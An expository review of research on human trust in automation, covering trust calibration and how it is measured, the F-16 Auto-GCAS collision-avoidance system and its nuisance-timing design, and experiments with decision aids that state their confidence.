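# Design features that sustain or repair human trust in automated systems under uncertainty and goal conflict

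## Trust in machines and what a designer can change

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to rely, or refuse to rely, on machines that act or decide for them. It developed around factories, cockpits and ships' bridges, where a human operator supervised a machine that did most of the work. It now includes self-driving cars, robots, chat assistants and programs that write and run code. Researchers ask when a person should let the machine act, when the person should step in, and how the machine's designer can help the person tell which is needed.

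Trust in automated systems is hard to sustain because they make errors that nobody foresaw and sometimes pursue something other than what the person relying on them wants, which researchers call misalignment. Better engineering reduces both problems but does not eliminate them. Designers therefore also work on how the system interacts with the person, including whether it shows how uncertain its output is, announces its next move, gives reasons or apologises. Judging whether these features work requires a definition of "trust", but researchers have used the word to mean several different things.

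### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The dominant definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that connected research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who could check every output without effort, or who had nothing to lose from a wrong one, would not need trust.

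A person relies on a system by accepting its advice or leaving it to act. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study of a navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the aid's mistakes caused a larger drop in trust and use among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

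Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral thesis on how trust in AI teammates breaks down and recovers, Kox (2025) treats it as a property of the machine and *perceived* trustworthiness as a judgement by the human. A designer can work on either. For example, a car maker can make a car more trustworthy by improving its brakes, or change only the driver's judgement by giving it a calmer voice.

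### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See give real examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators undertrusted their new automated controllers, rejected them, and lost much of their potential benefit.

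Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Besides a correct overall level of trust, they ask for resolution, meaning that trust should change as much as the system's capability does, and specificity, meaning that people should trust the right function at the right moment. A driver who lets the car steer on a dry motorway but takes the wheel in snow has specific trust.

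Miscalibrated trust does not reliably correct itself, because trust and reliance affect each other. An operator who distrusts a machine leaves it switched off and so never sees it perform well. The problem is worst with machines that carry out actions, such as automatic pump controllers, because the operator can see them work only while using them. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine improves. Conversely, people who highly trust a machine check it less, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

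Trust also lags behind changes in the machine's condition. In the experiments behind the review, a first-order differential equation described how trust changed after a fault. The largest effect was immediate and the rest followed an exponential curve, with a time constant that measured how quickly trust adjusted. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

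### What an error damages and what a goal conflict damages

A machine that never errs can still lose people's trust, because they judge more than competence. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reviewed the literature on trust between people and reduced the grounds for it to ability (whether the other party can do the task), benevolence (whether it has one's interests at heart) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). A weakness in any of the three can lower trust, according to the description of the model in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

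If a navigation app directs a driver onto a road that closed last week, the driver learns that its map is out of date and has reason to doubt its ability. Nothing suggests that the app is serving anyone else's interests. If the app instead finds the fastest route but sends the driver on a longer one to ease congestion across the city, the driver has reason to doubt its benevolence. Nothing has failed in this case, and a better map would not help. If the screen also labelled the detour "fastest route", the driver has reason to doubt the app's integrity as well.

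The two detours may look the same to the driver. Lee and See note that people infer how a machine works from what it does, and then infer what its designer intended from how it works, so they can mistake repeated errors for indifference or a deliberate choice for a glitch.

Machines have no motives, and Lee and See prefer the terms performance (what the system does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why somebody built it). They argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. Kox keeps the human terms, arguing that people attribute motives to machines anyway and that their trust depends on the motives they attribute.

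### Why neither problem goes away

Sensors detect only part of the world, and snow, smoke, dust or a weak data link can reduce what they detect. Conditions also change after the designer has finished. Lee and See conclude that design errors, poor maintenance and unanticipated variability make completely reliable automation unattainable. Systems that learn from data are also hard to understand because nobody wrote their rules down, and Kox observes that even experts cannot hold a complete and accurate picture of them. People also increasingly give a machine a goal and leave the method to it, so it may do the job correctly in a way that surprises them.

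Misalignment arises because people rank trade-offs differently, such as speed against safety or one person's risk against a group's. Many systems also serve several parties at once, including the user, the user's employer, the company that built the system, and bystanders. More data can reduce a system's errors, but it cannot settle which of two people should bear a risk. Somebody has to choose, usually in advance, and the person who loses by that choice then relies on a machine that is misaligned with their interests even though it works as intended.

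### The features a designer can add

Six groups of features recur in attempts to keep or restore trust under these conditions.

| Feature | What the system does | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Attaches a number, a word or a graphic to its output to show how likely the output is to be right | The person checks the doubtful outputs and accepts the others |
| Announced intentions | Shows what it is about to do | The person can prepare or object before it happens |
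| Explanations | Gives the reasons for an output, or the cause of a failure | The person can judge whether the reasons hold and whether the failure will recur |
| Apologies and promises | Acknowledges fault, expresses regret or commits to doing better | The person feels less wronged and gives the system another chance |
| Predictable behaviour | Acts alike in like conditions | The person learns where it fails and works around the fault |
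| Visible limits and controls | Shows where it should not operate, and offers ways to stop, override or confine it | The person relies on it only within those bounds, and a mistake costs less |

Kox sorts such measures by timing (preventing a loss of trust or repairing it) and by content (informing or appealing to feeling). The second distinction matters more for calibration. A statement of uncertainty gives the person information about the next output, but an apology does so only if it comes with an explanation or a correction. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 publications, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) class a human-like appearance and a good reputation as sources of unwarranted trust, because both can raise trust without making the system more reliable. An apology alone seems to belong in the same category.

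Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's inner workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. An explanation also leaves the machine unchanged. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test platform for adjusting trust while a person uses an AI system, distinguishes explanation, which acts on the person, from correction, which acts on the machine. Which of the two better suits people who trust a system too much remains open, because the platform's interaction logs did not separate their effects.

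Predictability has the strongest support in the older evidence. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with erratic results reduced trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, because they could allow for it. This is about the closest the early literature comes to showing that people can keep appropriate trust in a machine that makes errors.

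### How researchers measure trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) divides methods of measuring trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Self-report mostly means questionnaires. McGrath and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), validated a standard 12-item questionnaire for current AI systems and developed a three-item version. Many experimenters instead ask a single question repeatedly during the task. These ratings show trust falling after an error and then recovering, but a single question is a cruder measure than a questionnaire. Behavioural measures record how often people accept advice, hand over a task or take back control.

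People's trust in a system often differs from how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study using interviews and student think-aloud sessions, students doubted the competence of AI systems and complained of invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on the systems heavily. Social barriers made it harder for them to consult the human experts they trusted more. Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust because, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, someone who delegates a lot may simply want less work.

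Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was appropriate. Suppose an aid gives correct advice in 80 cases out of 100, and a user accepts 70 of the correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The designer then adds a friendlier interface, and the user accepts 75 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 78 cases to 93, and trust ratings have probably risen too, but 10 of the 15 extra acceptances are mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance. In this example, under-reliance fell from 12.5% to about 6%, while over-reliance rose from 40% to 90%.

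Wischnewski and colleagues left out of their survey any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because an experimenter who doesn't know how capable the system is can't tell whether a rise in trust was deserved. Most of the remaining studies only tested whether people rated a reliable system above an unreliable one. This test is weak because people can pass it while overtrusting both systems. Only 18 papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants sorted images for dangerous vehicles, and the researchers could calculate how many images a participant should delegate to an automated aid. Delegating 18 images counted as overtrust, and delegating only 10 counted as undertrust.

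Results look discouraging when researchers apply the stricter standard. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and coded the design intervention as having a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Comparing trust with trustworthiness can also produce misleading results. On the *CRiDiT* platform, every session began in a state of undertrust, before the person and the system had interacted, because the two scores came from different kinds of evidence and did not share a scale.

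### Is calibration the right goal?

Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, question whether designers should aim for calibrated trust. Their objection carries some weight because John Lee also co-authored the 2004 review. They argue that research on calibration assumes a supervisor who watches a machine and decides whether to use it. More capable automation works alongside people, each influences the other, and their goals may differ. Chiou and Lee therefore think designers should support a continuing process of trusting through the machine's "responsivity", rather than maximise or calibrate trust. They suggest that, for such systems, the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability.

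In a companion piece, Chiou and Jessica Lee (*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*) define responsivity as the ability to anticipate what a situation calls for and respond usefully, given the goals in play. They accept that people need good information, but argue that hard decisions stay hard even when everybody has it, and that too much of it tires people into handing the decision over. They propose five criteria for a responsive machine. It has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it lacks them; it anticipates the person's needs; it makes the division of work clear; it follows changes in its surroundings; and it puts shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the goals of the person beside it, which means it will sometimes refuse what that person wants.

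Defenders of calibration have a good reply to part of this criticism, because they already treat calibration as an ongoing process. Lee and See's model is a loop, and Kox describes calibrated trust as subject to constant adjustment. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls calibration a necessary condition for the most appropriate decision. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option according to the circumstances and learns from the results, to indicate when a person should take the AI's advice and when to decide alone. The indicator raised performance in every test. Responsivity has no comparable record. Chiou and Jessica Lee acknowledge the criticism that the relational view needs to be made testable, and their criteria had not yet been tested with human participants. Until researchers can measure responsivity, people could still overtrust a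 machine that only seems attentive.

The other part of the objection still holds. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration for "small-world" problems, where the options and outcomes are known and an answer can be right or wrong. They reject it as a general standard for "large-world" problems, where people are still working out what they want and no one can say what advice would have been correct. Advocates of a stricter, decision-theoretic version of calibration assume that the person's goals are already known, and Benk and Sokol answer that this leaves out the difficulty.

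Goal conflicts involve both calibration and the relationship between person and machine. Whose interests a system serves is usually a matter of fact, so trust in its benevolence, like trust in its ability, can be well or badly calibrated. A driver who knows that a navigation app puts the city first can use that knowledge to decide whether to use the app, but still gets home late if they do. Whether and how far the app should give way when the driver objects is a question about the relationship that accurate trust does not settle.

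## The fighter jet system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is designed to take the controls without the pilot's approval when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, fly the aircraft clear and then return control to the pilot. The Air Force has used it in F-16s since 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation, distraction or a blackout in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, a description of the system by Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the Air Force and NASA, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

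Pilots and designers both want to prevent crashes, but their goals conflict over how close to the ground the aircraft may come. Fighter pilots have reasons to fly low and dive at targets, and they don't want to be interrupted. Collision-avoidance software works best with a wide margin, because recovering early leaves room for error, but a wider margin gives the pilot less freedom to fly the mission. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that pilots can also switch the system off. Too wide a margin could therefore lead pilots to do so and lose its protection.

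Pilots fiercely resisted the idea, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an ASASI presentation on why crews reject automation. In interviews for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues learned that some people in the Air Force even believed these crashes weeded out weak pilots. Advocates of Auto-GCAS therefore presented it as an improvement in combat as well as in safety.

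### How the system takes over

According to Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Auto-GCAS works in five steps:

1. The aircraft's navigation system places it on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. From the same map, it builds a profile of the ground that the aircraft could reach, given its position and current manoeuvre.
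4. It compares the path with the profile to determine whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it flies a recovery at the last moment and returns control as soon as the threat has passed.

The first version, begun in 1984, measured the distance to the ground with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers switched to the digital map in the early 1990s. The comparison also requires a model of the recovery, because the software has to calculate whether a pull-up that starts now would clear the ground.

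Three principles guided the design, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. The order matters when the principles conflict, for example in a steep dive that could be either an attack or an accident. Because "do not impede" outranks "avoid collision", the system has to wait as long as an alert pilot might still intend to pull up. According to Lyons and colleagues, the goal was a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents.

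This ranking publicly establishes whose interests prevail. A pilot who knows the ranking has reason to expect that the system will stay out of the way, which is different from believing that it works. One engineer in a survey by Niedober and colleagues drew the same distinction. Asked to mark how much pilots trusted Auto-GCAS, the engineer marked two points, one for trust that it would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere.

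### When a takeover becomes a nuisance

Engineers can do little with "do not impede" unless it is expressed as a number. Earlier work on ground collision tried to express it as height above the ground. The Auto-GCAS team measured time instead, in flight tests that began in 1997 with Swedish support.

The test pilots flew at terrain under various conditions and started their own recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded from these flights that pilots would consider a takeover a nuisance if it came more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard recovery would just miss the ground. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget.

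A rough calculation shows the advantage of setting the limit in time rather than height. An F-16 flying at 450 knots covers about 230 metres per second. In a 30-degree dive it loses about 115 metres of height each second, so starting the recovery 1.5 seconds early adds about 170 metres of clearance. In a 5-degree descent, it adds only about 30 metres. A fixed minimum height that was safe for the dive would set off constant recoveries in low flight. The same time limit also works for different aircraft, because the recovery model accounts for differences in manoeuvrability.

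The Air Force had already tried warnings, which leave the pilot in control. An official analysis in 2005–06 found that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Pilots switched off systems that gave too many unnecessary warnings, and a warning does not help an unconscious pilot. Niedober and colleagues argue from the flight tests that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. The warning must therefore come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment, which is earlier than the 1.5-second limit allows. They conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the designer has to remove the reaction time by automating the recovery.

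The argument takes a limit that the tests established for recoveries and applies it to warnings. A pilot might tolerate an early tone more readily than an early takeover, but the pilots who switched their warnings off had evidently stopped tolerating them.

The late timing also reduces the conflict of goals. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS does not activate sooner than they would pull up themselves. An alert pilot will therefore usually have pulled up already, and an activation is a sign that the pilot has lost track of the ground. The pilot's wish to fly undisturbed then matters little, because the pilot does not know what is about to happen.

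### How the limit became an error budget

The system cannot wait until the last possible moment because it cannot calculate that moment exactly. The map contains errors, the sensors locate the aircraft imprecisely, and the aircraft may not respond exactly as the model predicts. The engineers used the 1.5 seconds to allow for these errors.

To allow for error, the system starts the recovery before the last moment at which it would clear the ground if every estimate were exact. If this margin is smaller than the actual error, the aircraft may hit the ground, and if it is longer than 1.5 seconds, the pilot experiences the recovery as a nuisance. The map, sensors and model therefore had to be accurate enough for their combined error to fit within 1.5 seconds. Koltai and colleagues describe the recovery as starting at exactly 1.5 seconds, which would mean that the system always uses the full margin,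 whereas Niedober and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as the maximum.

Niedober and colleagues found that pilots add a safety buffer when turbulence, poor visibility or a rapidly changing attitude makes the situation uncertain. Auto-GCAS also responds to uncertainty by acting slightly earlier. It does not give the pilot a confidence estimate, which would be hard to use with about a second left.

The recovery is a roll to wings-level followed by a 5g pull, a climb that presses the pilot into the seat with five times the normal force of gravity. The engineers chose it after extensive flight evaluations and comments from pilots. It had to be aggressive because a gentle climb would have to start much earlier and would use up the allowance for nuisance activations. Pilots also learn this manoeuvre in training, so they can recognise it at once when the system performs it.

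### What engineers and test pilots reported

Two case studies examined trust in the system before it entered service. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots through questionnaires, interviews and observation at air bases, conferences and social events. All the pilots had flown with Auto-GCAS and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with it.

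Lyons and colleagues found four sources of trust in the test pilots' answers. The main one was that the system avoided false alarms. The others were its reliable performance in tests, the display that showed a recovery was coming, and the familiar manoeuvre. The pilots accepted the system much more readily once they no longer feared interference.

The pilots accepted a surprisingly high level of automation for people whose profession prizes control. Koltai and colleagues asked pilots and engineers for the highest level they would be comfortable with, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most pilots (64%) and engineers (80%) chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings.

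Both groups also plotted their trust against the system's capability on a graph, where a diagonal line represented trust that matched capability. The 11 test pilots who completed the graph generally began by undertrusting the system and moved close to the line as they gained experience, though they stayed slightly below it. The engineers also ended below it. The researchers attribute this to "healthy skepticism", which both professions teach.

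This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The participants judged the system's capability as well as their trust in it, so a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have appeared well calibrated. They also had to remember how they felt when they first heard of the system, in some cases many years before.

### What the display shows before a takeover

Before a recovery, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen through which the pilot looks ahead. They move inwards as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins. They warn the pilot that the system is about to take control, which gives the pilot a chance to pull up first.

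Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Developmental testers typically wanted them off, while operational testers typically wanted them on. Supporters valued the feedback, but opponents feared that pilots would use the chevrons to gauge how close to the ground they could fly. The same display would then help one pilot avoid a takeover and encourage another to take more risk. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found similar grounds for concern after the system entered service. F-16 pilots interviewed in the study's first year indicated that the chevrons could change how people fly.

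Some pilots may fly differently even without the display. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one of them reported flying lower, and more comfortably, because of it. This would be overtrust if the pilot assumed that the system always works. The 1.5-second limit also came from pilots who were relying on their own judgement. If protection makes pilots bolder, they will be comfortable closer to the ground, and the same recoveries will begin to feel early.

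### What operational pilots reported

Test pilots help shape a system and see it work many times, while ordinary squadron pilots receive it as a finished product. The Air Force began a four-year field study to find out how squadron pilots responded. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and a large survey sent out in April 2015.

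*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots using the technology acceptance model, which explains people's use of a technology by how useful and how easy to use they find it. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use, and perceived ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness. Ease of use may matter less for Auto-GCAS than for most technology because the system runs in the background and pilots mostly just have to leave it switched on.

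Only about 12% of the surveyed pilots had experienced an activation. The others had to rely on training, test results and what other people told them to believe that the system would save them in an emergency. But each flight without an unwanted takeover gave them some personal evidence that the system would not interfere with their flying ("do not impede").

In semi-structured interviews, Ho and colleagues found that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. When it malfunctioned, pilots tended to blame the hardware. That explanation limits the damage to trust, since a pilot can blame a bad component without doubting the timing of the recovery or the priorities behind it. But it improves calibration only if it is true, because a pilot who blames a component for a design flaw will keep relying on the flawed design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*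 reports that the squadron that had flight-tested Auto-GCAS was still testing fixes for problems from the field after it entered service.

The interviewed pilots also reported that activations did not harm reputations, which the researchers had not expected. An activation could have embarrassed everyone involved because of the old belief that good pilots do not fly into the ground. If pilots had expected ridicule after a recovery, they would have had a reason to switch the system off even if it worked well.

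### Rumours and rescue stories

Reputation affected trust long before most pilots could try the system. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying with it, because they respected the people who built it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer. False information spread in the same way. The researchers heard gossip that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else.

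Ho and colleagues list reliable performance, including lives saved, among the factors that informed pilots' trust. The first publicised save involved an F-16 over Syria, and Lachance reported in 2015 that researchers hoped for more such stories. Lockheed Martin later published cockpit video of a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

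Rescue stories are evidence of the system's ability, and they are much easier to remember than test reports. But they leave out unnecessary activations and the accidents that the system cannot prevent, so a pilot who hears only these stories could come to believe that the system always works.

The number of saves depends on who counts them:

| Source of the count | Date | Aircraft and pilots saved |
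|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | After July 2020 | 10 aircraft, 11 pilots |
| Air Force Safety Center | April 2022 | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s |
| Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary | December 2026 | At least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots |

The laboratory, AFRL, dated its latest confirmed save to July 2020. The Safety Center's figures, reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), are the most recent official count and the most complete, because they cover both types of aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's plan to install the system, quotes the newest figure, from the head of the Israeli subsidiary. That figure covers only the F-16 and has not risen since 2022, so it may be out of date.

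Even the official count of saves involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center credits the software with all three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. This disagreement is small relative to the total, and even the lowest count is good evidence that the system works as its designers intended.

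### Which feature earned the trust?

It is harder to say why pilots trust the system. Every pilot in these studies judged a system that combined late timing, a familiar manoeuvre, good performance and a growing reputation, and no study had a comparison group using a version that lacked one of these features. The test pilots named false alarms as their main concern, but people can be wrong about the causes of their own attitudes. Performance and reputation are especially difficult to separate because each publicised save improved both.

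The early participants were also likely to favour the system because they had helped to develop or test it, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both case studies, had written technical work on the system's terrain data. The later studies partly avoid this problem by asking operational pilots, but they still rely on self-reports. The survey can show that pilots who find the system useful tend to use it, but not which came first.

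The earlier warning systems, which addressed the same danger, offer a rough comparison. Pilots switched them off because of nuisance warnings. This supports the idea that timing matters, with evidence from behaviour as well as opinion. But those systems also left the recovery to the pilot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing either.

Koltai and colleagues propose a more controlled test of the chevrons. Some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare how low the two groups flew, how much they trusted the system and how much risk they perceived. Researchers could use the same method to test the timing of recoveries, by starting them 1, 2 or 3 seconds before the last possible moment, and the choice of manoeuvre, by using an unfamiliar one that clears the ground equally well.

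Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. If squadrons receive it at different times, researchers could compare how low pilots fly with and without it in real flights, and record how often they switch it off.

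## Decision aids that state how sure they are

Unlike Auto-GCAS, many systems only give advice, which a person has seconds or minutes to accept or reject. These systems, called decision aids, can show how likely each recommendation is to be right.

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time at some task. An aid is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the cases and 65% of the time on the rest, so someone who always follows it is right 85% of the time. If the aid marks which cases it is sure of, the person can follow it on those and decide alone on the others. This raises accuracy to 90% (two thirds of 95% plus one third of 80%), although neither the person nor the aid has become better at the task. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) uses the term complementary performance for this result, in which people and AI decide better together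 than either does alone.

The calculation assumes that the confidence signal is accurate. If the aid marked cases at random, it would be right 85% of the time on both marked and unmarked cases. The same strategy would then score about 83%, which is worse than always following the aid.

It also assumes that the person is equally accurate on both kinds of case, but cases that are hard for the aid are often hard for people too. Someone who is right 87.5% of the time on the aid's sure cases and 65% of the time on the others still averages 80% alone. But deciding alone on the doubtful cases now gains nothing, because the combined score is 85%, the same as the aid's. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared the person's and the AI's chances of being right case by case, and the researchers suspected that the two could get largely the same cases right.

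### Instructor pilots and aircraft icing

An early experiment found the kind of benefit suggested by the example. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. A neural network advised them on detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

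The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the display improved both the pilots' judgement of the aid and the outcome of the flight.

However, the pilots did not use the display perfectly. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. Low confidence is a reason to check the advice, but always rejecting it can greatly reduce accuracy in a task with two options. In the earlier example, the aid's low-confidence advice is right 65% of the time. A person who always did the opposite would be right on only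 35% of those cases and 75% overall, which is worse than working without the aid.

### Stated uncertainty before a mistake

A confidence figure might also protect trust when the aid is wrong. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) tested this with 64 civilians and 65 soldiers in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. Each participant watched videos of two house searches in virtual reality, filmed from the searcher's point of view. In each house, a small drone scouted ahead and reported on every floor. One drone included a confidence percentage in its reports and the other did not.

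On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, in one version with 80% certainty. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, with 70% certainty, but the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. On the third, it again reported that the way was clear, with 75% certainty, and participants did not yet know whether it was right. They rated their trust once on each floor, on a six-point scale.

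Among civilians, average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the mistake and then recovered to 3.29. The two drones had almost equal ratings before the mistake, so stating uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the mistake, the drone that gave percentages was rated 0.43 points higher than the other, and on the third floor it was still 0.35 points ahead.

On average, soldiers also trusted the drone more when it gave percentages (3.54 against 3.35), but their trust did not fall significantly less after the mistake. This is weak evidence that soldiers respond differently, because the researchers analysed the two groups separately and the soldiers' result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09). Half of the participants heard an apology after the mistake, and stating uncertainty did not strengthen its effect in either group.

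It makes sense for trust to fall less after a stated 70%, because a person who expects three failures in ten learns little from one. But this holds only if the 70% is accurate, and participants could not know whether it was. The experimenters had written the percentages, and participants saw each drone be right once and wrong once. Participants also made no decisions, because the searcher in the video walked on regardless of what they thought. Kox and colleagues therefore showed that stating uncertainty can raise trust and reduce its loss, but not that it leads people to rely on the drone at the right moments.

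### Confidence figures that did not improve decisions

When researchers measured decisions, the results were less encouraging. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid called Caskade. It recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. In an experiment with 56 students, half saw a percentage beside each recommendation. Caskade made more mistakes on harder problems, and its stated confidence fell accordingly:

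| Difficulty of the problem | Turn recommendations | Stated confidence | Recommendations that were right | How often students complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The percentages did not significantly affect compliance, the safety of the manoeuvres or trust. Students who saw them complied with 75% of the turn recommendations, compared with 72% for those who did not. The students with percentages complied somewhat more often with the eight wrong recommendations (61% against 51%), though this difference could easily be chance. The sample was small, and a Bayesian test favoured "no effect" on overall compliance by only about three to one.

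The table suggests two explanations. First, Caskade's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points from easy to hard problems, but its stated confidence fell by 15 at most, so a student who read 78% on one problem and 67% on the next had little reason to treat them differently. Second, students may not have needed the percentages. The compliance rates in the table follow the aid's accuracy, even though they cover both groups and half of the students saw no percentages. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from the feedback after each problem that Caskade did worse on the hard ones.

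Tatasciore and colleagues avoided both problems and still found no overall benefit from stating the aid's confidence. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the training explained that these meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate, and the researchers assigned them to missions at random, so the less confident label was no more likely to appear on missions the student would find harder. Both assumptions of the constructed example therefore held, at least roughly.

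The students paid attention to the labels. They accepted 91% of the correct advice labelled "highly confident" and 87% of the correct advice labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident" and 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident". But these shifts cancelled out, and students with labels were no better than students without them at telling good advice from bad.

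The labels also could not have helped much. In practice missions without the aid, students chose correctly about 83% of the time. They would have reached 86% or 87% by following the aid on the half of cases where it was highly confident and deciding alone on the rest. Their acceptance rates imply that they scored about 84% or 85% with or without labels, so the best simple use of the labels would have gained them only about two points. The aid beat the students by about seven points on its highly confident cases, compared with 15 points over the person in the constructed example.

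### Showing how the aid reached its advice

A percentage gives a person reason to doubt a recommendation but doesn't help them find the mistake. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses "transparency" to mean showing the calculation behind the advice, which is more useful for this purpose. The 193 participants did a similar vehicle task with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. All saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Those in the high-transparency groups also saw which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score. If the aid had overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph.

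Seeing the calculation reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and participants reported a lower workload. They had to judge the aid's information as well as choose a vehicle. The share of cases in which they accepted correct advice and also judged the information correctly rose from 88% to 94%. Participants trusted the 90% aid more than the 65% aid, and seeing the calculation did not change either trust rating.

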